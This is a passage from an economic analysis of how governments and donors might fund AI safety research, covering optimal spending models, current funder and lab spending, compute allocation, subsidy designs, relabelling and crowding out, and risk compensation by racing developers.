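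This is a good reason to subsidise only work that the recipient shares with others. Exceptions include research that shows how to defeat a safeguard or that would help others build more capable models. But where a catastrophe could cross borders, a country that keeps a safety method secret also harms itself, because a rival's system may be the one that fails.

### How much a society should spend

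In the ten-country example, the value of research is an assumption, but Jones derives it from the value of the lives at stake. In his model, a single society can spend part of its income for several years to lower a one-time risk of extinction at the end of that period. Because the society decides as a whole, free riding doesn't arise, and the result corresponds to the joint optimum.

In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody does anything about it, and it arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With these numbers, the society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

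Jones then varied the assumptions in ten million simulations, drawing the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent and the removable share from 0 to 100 percent. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. These figures leave out future generations. Counting a future population as large as today's raises the average to 18.4 percent of GDP, and the best level is then at least 1 percent in 84 percent of the simulations.

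The result depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's approximation, the benefit of the first dollar is

effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake.

In the baseline, effectiveness, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, is 0.5, and the number of years is 10. The lives that the removable risk threatens are worth 60 percent of a year's GDP, so the first dollar brings a benefit of about $3 (0.5 × 10 × 0.6). If spending were only a fifth as effective, the first dollar would bring a benefit of 60 cents, and the society should spend nothing. Under the exact formula, with the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if a year's GDP would remove more than about 15 percent of the removable risk.

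Nobody has measured how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones draws this effectiveness evenly from 0 to 99 percent, so it averages about one half. If that is too optimistic, many more cases would justify no spending. The 65 percent is the share of his assumed cases that justify spending, not the probability that spending is justified. The model also converts money into safety without accounting for who would do the research. One percent of American GDP is almost $300 billion a year, and no government could hire enough competent safety researchers at short notice to use that much money.

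Still, the calculation suggests that a large country may have reason to pay even if no other country does. Jones compares the risk to the coronavirus pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent and gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

The paper raises the idea of a GPU tax to fund safety research only as a question on its last page, and its model can't answer that question because it doesn't include labs. The tax and the research funding also need separate justifications. The right tax depends on how much harm an extra chip does, while the right research budget depends on how much safety a dollar buys, so there is no reason for the tax revenue to match the budget. A tax on every GPU would also make safety research more expensive, unless the government refunded the tax on GPUs used for that research.

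### What funders and labs spend now

Spending on reducing AI risk has grown quickly. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, put it at $10 million to $50 million in 2020, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The figures for individual funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026.

Most of the expected growth comes from three organisations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, would go from $400 million to $1 billion, Longview Philanthropy from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. These figures are best guesses, and Longview's, for instance, comes from doubling its growth over half a year. Some grants appear twice because one funder gives money to another. The totals also include work other than safety research, such as policy and training.

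Government spending is harder to add up. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union set up institutes and programmes. But its grant records are probably incomplete, since they include only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

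Anthropic's draft share prospectus does not disclose how much the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The prospectus calls the returns on that spending unclear and says that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

The best available figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), which reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. Among research tasks carried out by AI agents, the share was 12 percent. Infobae also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small share of effort.

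Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that $5.93 billion went to safety throughout the period, the company spent roughly $360 million on safety compute, excluding salaries.

| Spending | Rough amount | Main weakness of the figure |
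|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders, 2025 | $550 million | Best guesses, with some double counting |
| Philanthropic funders, expected in 2026 | $1.8 billion | Partly extrapolated from half a year |
| Anthropic's safety compute, first half of 2026 | $360 million | Assumes that one week was typical |

These sums are tiny next to the spending in Jones's results. Even if governments and the other labs together spent ten times as much as Anthropic does on safety compute, the total for 2026 would be about $10 billion, or 3 percent of the $300 billion that 1 percent of American GDP would provide. That spending could go to any measure that lowers the risk, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research alone. A GPU tax might also raise little. On the same figures, a 10 percent tax on all of Anthropic's compute would have brought in about $0.9 billion in those six months.

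### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

A lab that does more safety research needs compute as well as money, and it has to take that compute from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether it should come from customers or from capability research. In the scenario from his work on pauses, half of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. A regulator wants to lower the 75 percent risk of catastrophe without making customers lose more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months of development, or about two months' worth.

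Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the services they receive but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research does delay them, though customers lose nothing at first. As with a pause, the delay gives safety researchers more time but prolongs exposure to each model. In the baseline, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so a percentage point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

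But slowing capability research also delays the point when the lab finishes it and frees up half its compute. If customers can use all of the freed compute, their share jumps to 95 percent, so each month of delay is a month without that larger share. If they can't use any of it, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose much less from the delay. The table shows the effect of one more percentage point of safety compute, once customers have given up enough compute to raise the safety share to 14.8 percent. Services are measured in units of Gan's index, in which the 18 months at full speed total 31.3.

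| Source of the extra compute | Cumulative hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 95% of compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 45% | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. The two sources are equally good if customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after completion. If customers would get more than that, the extra compute should come from them. If they would get less, some of it should also come from capability research.

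Doing more of the safety research early lowers the risk further. If the lab holds its safety share at 14.8 percent throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through the capability range, the chance falls to 51 percent, with no greater loss to customers. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the later danger. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted early, because the lab has fewer chips then and its models are less useful. Starting with a low safety share and raising it later could be worthwhile only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period.

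If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. All these figures rely on Gan's fitted safety productivity and keep capability research fixed at half of compute, so the lab can't use its safety gains to go faster.

The early start is a more useful result than the 63.5 percent threshold, which is very sensitive to the assumptions. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of compute. If it rose with the fourth root, some of the extra compute should always come from capability research. If it rose with the three-quarters power, all of it should come from customers, even in the 45 percent case. A lab that already devotes more than 64 percent of its compute to capability research should also take the extra compute from that research, because each percentage point it gives up then causes so little delay. According to Anthropic's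 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that it should slow capability research. However, that 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, and the comparable figure for 2025 was 62 percent, just below the cutoff.

Unlike other slowdowns, taking the compute for safety research from customers delays no new capabilities, so a foreign rival gains no time, but the lab loses revenue. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. It would give up almost $7 in sales for each dollar's worth of compute it moved from customers to safety research, so a subsidy that paid only for the compute would not persuade it to do so.

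### What each kind of subsidy can verify

Governments and donors can support safety research with grants or matching funds. Governments can also offer tax credits or require labs to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research. These policies differ mostly in what officials can check.

| Policy | What officials can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | That the work took place and what it found | That nobody would have done it anyway |
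| Matching funds | That the partner paid its part | That the partner's money is new |
| Tax credit | What the company spent | That the spending was on safety |
| Mandatory safety share | How much compute the lab used for work it labels safety | That the label is accurate and the work is useful |

Grants let experts judge proposals before funding them and require that the results be published. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, chose a recent group of projects from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund totals a little over $10 million. Outside researchers may also lack access to the most important models, which a university grant can't provide.

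Matching funds come closest to the solution in the ten-country example, because each dollar a contributor gives leads to more research. They also show that the partner values the work enough to pay for some of it, which is useful when officials can't judge its quality themselves.

Arbel proposes a tax credit, which can fund researchers inside the labs without officials having to choose projects. But it helps only companies that owe tax, unless the government pays out the unused part. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to The Indian Express, so a credit against tax on its profits would have been worth nothing to it that year.

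A mandatory share costs the government little, and it works even if the lab would rather use the compute for something else. Its effect depends heavily on how the rule defines the share. Gan mentions that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, a fifth of today's stock will be just over 1 percent of its stock in two years. A rule that requires a share of whatever compute the lab has at the time avoids this problem.

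### Relabelling

A lab can collect a tax credit for safety research, or avoid a penalty for missing a mandatory safety share, by relabelling other work as safety research. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on safety and $9 billion on capability research, and the government offers a 50 percent credit for safety spending. The lab gains another $500 million if it relabels $1 billion of its capability research as safety research, without changing the work it does.

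Firms could do much of this relabelling without lying, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so its figure of 6 percent of research compute for safety is conservative. Anthropic chose that rule when no subsidy depended on it. If another 4 percent of its research compute served both purposes, counting that compute as safety work would raise the safety share to 10 percent.

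Gan reports that the 6 percent figure rests on best-effort labels and that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool rather than by workload. Labs do not yet keep the records needed to audit safety shares. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that outside evaluators will monitor such metrics. They could check the totals fairly easily, but they would also need enough expertise to recognise capability research labelled as safety work. The AI Futures Project's proposed publication requirement would reduce the incentive to mislabel research.

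Correct labels may be worth more to a regulator than a better estimate of how productive safety research is. Gan compared fixed compute shares across 13 versions of the technology. Where safety work doesn't also advance capability, a share chosen in ignorance of its productivity leaves the risk within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed share he tested. Where it does, the choice can be almost 6 points worse. (A regulator that wants to guarantee a limit on risk is in a different position, because there safety productivity decides what it can promise.)

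### Crowding out private effort

Even honest safety research adds less when it replaces work that others would have funded. In the ten-country example, suppose a philanthropist gives $10 billion for research. Each country still wants total spending of $20 billion, so the countries cut their own spending from $20 billion to $10 billion and the total doesn't change. The gift raises the total only if it exceeds $20 billion. A matching subsidy avoids this problem because it lowers the price countries pay for further research.

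Labs are unlikely to cut their spending dollar for dollar. They need some safety research to sell a reliable product, and a university's findings can't fully replace work on a lab's own models. But partial crowding out can make a subsidy expensive. If a 50 percent tax credit leads a lab to raise its safety spending from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, the government pays $600 million for $200 million of extra research, or $3 per extra dollar.

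The government could pay only for spending above last year's level. The same lab would then get a credit of $100 million. But a lab that had always spent heavily on safety might get nothing, while a careless rival could collect the credit for catching up. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any intervention to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs, and this credit would fail that test. Measuring every lab against a common standard, such as 5 percent of its research compute, would treat cautious labs more fairly, but the government would pay some labs for work they already do.

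Subsidies can also crowd out other safety work when researchers are scarce. If the number of qualified researchers is fixed for the next few years, doubling the budget mostly doubles their pay, and a government grant may simply move a researcher from a lab to a university. Subsidies for training and access to compute would then add more research than subsidies for projects, though training takes years to produce results. Gan's argument for spending early therefore also supports training people before the most dangerous models arrive.

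## When safer technology leads developers to go faster

A subsidy can fund safety research that works and still reduce risk only slightly if developers respond by going faster. Economists use the term risk compensation for cases where people take more risk because a protective measure has made each risky act safer. Unlike crowding out, it can happen even if labs don't change their own safety spending.

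### What happened when cars became safer

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that these rules hadn't reduced deaths. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes him as being most confident that regulation had "not affected the highway death rate". He argued that drivers in safer cars took more risks, and that the additional deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

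Other researchers soon disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to studies in which seat belts and the new car designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but it was much smaller than the protection from the devices. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found a larger offset, though their estimates were imprecise.

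Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* that most tests have found some offsetting behaviour, but these tests used aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers responded. The offset on ordinary roads is therefore probably real but partial. It seems to be larger on racetracks, since *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties on average.

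### Partial, exact and more than complete offsets

Better safety methods make it less risky to develop AI quickly, because a lab that can reliably catch a dangerous model before release has less to fear from rushing to build the next one. *When is AI safety research harmful* notes that obvious failures can also keep a system off the market, since nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Research that fixed those failures but missed a rarer, catastrophic one could make a dangerous system profitable to sell.

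How much of the added safety developers give back depends on how quickly the gains from speed run out. As an illustration, let x be the speed of development and s the level of safety, and let the hazard be

x^k · e^(−s)/k,

where k measures how steeply danger rises with speed. One more unit of speed is worth B·x^(−γ) to the developer, measured against its loss in a catastrophe. If γ is 0, every extra unit is worth the same. If γ is 1, doubling the speed halves the value of the next unit. The developer speeds up until the gain from another unit equals the hazard it adds:

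B·x^(−γ) = x^(k−1) · e^(−s).

Solving this for x and putting the answer back into the hazard shows that an increase of s in safety multiplies the chosen risk by

e^(s(1−γ)/(k−1+γ)).

When γ is below 1, the exponent is positive, so safer technology leads to more risk. The table uses k = 2 and a safety method that halves the risk at any given speed.

| | Speed | Risk per month | Risk per unit of progress |
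|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | Doubles | Doubles | Unchanged |
| γ = 1 | Rises by 41% | Unchanged | Falls by 29% |
| γ = 2 | Rises by 26% | Falls by 21% | Falls by 37% |
| Any γ, with a binding speed cap | Unchanged | Halves | Halves |

The last column matters if the danger ends once developers safely reach some level of capability. In that case, at γ = 0, the monthly risk doubles but lasts half as long, so the total risk is unchanged. If development has no such end point, the monthly figure is the better measure of risk.

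The formula also helps explain the difference between roads and racetracks. A commuter who drives twice as fast saves only a quarter as much time from the next kilometre per hour, so γ is 2. For a racing driver, a little more speed can decide who wins, so the value of extra speed may hardly fall as the driver goes faster. Nobody has measured γ for AI labs, but for a lab in a close race it is probably closer to the racing driver's.

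### When more risk is worth taking

A rise in risk isn't necessarily bad. People fly more because planes are safe, and accept a few crashes in return. Whether the added risk is a problem depends on whether those who choose the speed also bear the danger. Cafe Hayek (2006), an economics blog, makes this point about cars. If drivers endangered only themselves and completely offset a safety rule by driving more recklessly, the rule would waste little more than paperwork, but reckless driving also endangers pedestrians and cyclists.

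In a made-up example of the case γ = 0, each unit of speed earns a developer $10 billion a year. The expected harm to everyone at speed x is x²/2 billion dollars a year. A new method then halves the harm at any given speed. The table gives all amounts in billions of dollars a year.

| | Developer bears all harm, before | After | Developer bears a tenth, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed chosen | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
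| Gain | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected harm to everyone | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Net result for society | +50 | +100 | −4,000 | −8,000 |

The new method doubles expected harm in both cases. Society is still better off if the developer bears all of the harm, because it then speeds up only as far as the gains justify. But a developer that bears only a tenth of the harm was already going far too fast before it had the new method.

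When γ is below 1, society gains from the method only if the developer bears more than (1 − γ)/k of the harm, which is one half in the example. If the lab's owners bear only 1 percent of the harm from a catastrophe, society gains only if γ is above 0.98, and at that value the new method raises monthly risk by less than 1 percent. When a lab bears so little of the harm, almost any noticeable rise in risk leaves society worse off, unless the public gets large benefits from AI that the lab doesn't.

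### Labs that are already going as fast as they can

Risk compensation can occur only if developers are holding back to begin with. *Notes on risk compensation* shows this with a model of one lab that chooses its capability C, given an amount S of safety work done by others. The lab avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S). If it does, its payoff is C + k, where k now stands for the value of life without AI. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k.

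When k is 1 and the lab has one unit of safety work, it builds nothing and the risk is zero. With two units it finds AI worth building, and the risk is 39 percent. With four it is 53 percent. If capability has no limit, more safety work keeps raising the risk towards 63 percent. If the lab can't get beyond a capability of 3, however much it spends, it reaches that limit at four units of safety work. Because it can't speed up any more, further safety work lowers the risk, to 31 percent at eight units and about 10 percent at thirty.

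One commenter on the post objects that safety work is simply good because AI labs show little restraint. The author agrees that labs showed little restraint at the time but expects this to change. By 2026 it had changed somewhat, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed work over safety concerns. The more often a lab holds back for fear of an accident, the more a new safety method could speed it up.

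*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore the same problem with competing companies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can eliminate the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough that everyone adopts. Companies that care somewhat about safety use the breakthrough to build more capable and riskier systems. Those that ignore safety are already near the highest performance they can afford, so the breakthrough makes their systems safer. In the model, a large improvement therefore makes systems safer where a small one may not, because it brings companies up to that limit.

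In the model, a breakthrough can also increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The increase requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race. The doubling of risk in the first table has a similar weakness, since it occurs only if the gains from speed never shrink.

### Cheaper compute and subsidies to one competitor

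Some subsidies let the lab decide how much to spend on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study subsidies for compute, which a lab can use to make its system safer or improve its performance. A lab's chance of winning a fixed prize equals its share of the industry's total performance. A disaster cancels the prize and harms every lab.

The effect of cheaper compute depends on three numbers. Safety improves with compute at a rate α, performance improves at a rate β, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If a lab doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by the factor

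2^(α − θβ).

Let α and β both be 0.5, and let the odds of safety start at 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance. If θ is 0, doubling all compute raises the chance of safety to 93 percent. If θ is 1, nothing changes, and if θ is 2, the chance falls to 86 percent. For identical labs, more expensive compute therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on GPUs could make AI more dangerous if safety research benefits more from cheap chips than capability research does.

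Jensen and colleagues then let the price differ between labs.

| Who gets cheaper compute | Effect on the chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|
| One lab, by a very large amount | Approaches 100 percent |
| The stronger lab | Usually better than helping the weaker one if performance makes safety much harder |
| A lab that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does | Better than helping the rival, if only the winner can cause a disaster |
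| A lab that would lose more in a disaster | Often worse than helping the rival |

A very large subsidy can work because no rival can keep up, so the favoured lab can afford to spend on safety. A smaller one may only intensify the race. Even a very large subsidy may fail if the lab values better AI for its own sake, because the lab then has a reason to hurry even without rivals. A subsidy that large would also give one company control of the industry.

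Helping the stronger lab reduces some of the pressure on it in the same way. But if safety and performance hardly conflict, both labs would invest in safety anyway, and a wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. This matters when either lab can cause a disaster. In one example, where the stronger lab is twice as productive and the subsidy halves its compute price, no subsidy is safest once the conflict between safety and performance is severe enough.

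The last row of the table is the most surprising. If the cautious lab gets the subsidy, its reckless rival sacrifices safety to keep up, and the cautious lab may be unable to make up for that. If the reckless lab gets the subsidy, its lead eases the pressure to race, and the cautious lab doesn't sacrifice much safety to catch up. The direction of the effect depends on the model's other parameters. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving many cases on a computer and didn't prove them. The results are a reason to doubt that subsidizing the cautious lab is always right, but they are too weak to justify subsidizing the reckless one.

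### Cheaper precautions or safer shortcuts

The type of safety research matters as well as who gets the money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus precautions wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals its level of precautions, so a level of 0.5 means a 50 percent chance of disaster.

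Suppose that two teams care only about their own success, that neither team knows either team's ability, and that μ is 1. Each team then takes half precautions, and the risk is 50 percent. We can extend the model to compare two breakthroughs. If the first halves the performance that teams lose by taking precautions, which has the same effect as raising μ to 2, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. If instead the second makes skipping precautions half as dangerous, both teams skip them altogether and the risk stays at 50 percent. The risk is also 50 percent with both breakthroughs, so the second eliminates the benefit of the first.

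A subsidy should therefore favour methods that make a system safer without making it slower or less useful. *Notes on risk compensation* also recommends protecting the systems that labs will release anyway, without making it equally safe to release the much more capable ones they are holding back.

More rivals and more hostility also raise the risk in most cases. With μ at 2 and no information about ability, the chance of disaster is zero for two teams that care only about themselves and 60 percent for five. If each of the five regards a rival's success as half as good as its own, the risk is 20 percent. Information also raises the risk, which goes from zero to 33 percent when the two teams know their own abilities. It reaches 42 percent when they also know each other's, because a leader with a close rival skimps on precautions. The model covers a one-off race in which teams can't agree to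 stop, so it leaves out the benefit of monitoring in the dynamic races described earlier.

### How much labs might give back

Gan quantifies the offset in his scenario with three racing labs by varying how much each month of safety research achieves and letting the labs change their speed in response.

| Safety productivity (baseline = 1) | Risk if labs keep their original speed | Compute for capability research in the race | Risk in the race | Safety gain given back |
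|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

By going faster, the labs cancel between a quarter and a third of the gain. In the first row, safety research achieves too little for a month of delay to help much, so labs race as fast as they can. Improving poor safety research can therefore have the opposite effect and slow a race, because waiting becomes more useful. Amodei's argument that a slowdown is more useful now than it was in 2023 fits this pattern.

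There is also a little experimental evidence. In a race run by Fernández Domingos and Han, volunteers were only slightly more careful when the maximum risk was 60 percent than when it was 10 percent. If the chance of a setback rises in proportion to unsafe choices, the average risk was about 34 percent in the first group and 6.4 percent in the second. With unchanged behaviour it would have fallen to 5.6 percent, so the second group's less careful play offset very little of the reduction in risk.

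Evidence from real AI releases is much harder to interpret. *Notes on risk compensation* conjectures that training models on human feedback, which makes them more reliable, may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models. The delays of 2026 are also ambiguous. If OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run because its new safeguards were ready, then the run would have resumed earlier had the safeguards been ready earlier. But the halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's postponed pretraining show that safety work can accompany delay as well as release. Measuring the offset would require knowing when each lab would have gone ahead with weaker safeguards.

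### When a subsidy needs a cap or a tax

A subsidy can still be a good investment even if labs offset part of its benefit by going faster. If they cancelled a third of the $100 billion benefit of the $5 billion safety project in the earlier example, the project would still be worth about $67 billion to society. A government can also subsidise safety research without limiting speed if labs are already going as fast as their chips allow, or if the research makes precautions cheaper.

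A cap or tax becomes necessary when developers bear little of the harm and their extra speed cancels nearly all of the safety gain, or more than all of it. For the developer that bears a tenth of the harm, the best cap before the new method is a speed of 10, which leaves society $50 billion a year better off than no development. With that cap in place, the method halves the expected harm and raises society's net gain to $75 billion a year. If the regulator then raises the cap to 20, the gain is $100 billion. A subsidy of $20 billion a year for the method would therefore be worth paying under either cap, but without a cap the method makes society $4 trillion a year worse off.

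A tax of $9 billion per unit of speed would produce the same speeds, 10 before the method and 20 after it, at an unchanged rate. But the tax relies on the developer to judge how well the method works. If the developer believed that a useless method had halved the risk, it would still speed up to 20, and the expected harm of $200 billion would cancel the entire gain. A cap of 10 would keep the developer at that speed until the regulator had tested the method.

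Under a ceiling on monthly risk, like the one Gan studies, a lab at the ceiling can use any safety improvement to go faster, which a cap on speed would prevent. With k = 2, a method that halves the risk lets the lab go 41 percent faster at the same monthly risk and finish 29 percent sooner. The subsidy then shortens the period of exposure but leaves the monthly risk unchanged.

In Gan's race model, limiting speed lowers the chance of catastrophe more than extra safety research does. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers that chance only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs put all their remaining compute into capability research. The common speed limit described earlier lowers it to 6 percent with a 5 percent safety share, and to 4 percent with a 25 percent share.

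Strict limits hold back useful development when the danger turns out to be small. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) compares punishing unsafe developers with rewarding safe ones. Punishment improves behaviour in a wider range of cases, but if it is too strong, it also suppresses fast development that would have been worth its low risk. This favours starting with subsidies while the danger is modest and having a cap ready for more capable systems. Developers need time to turn a new safety method into extra speed, and the risk is lower until they do, so the government has some time to put the cap in place.
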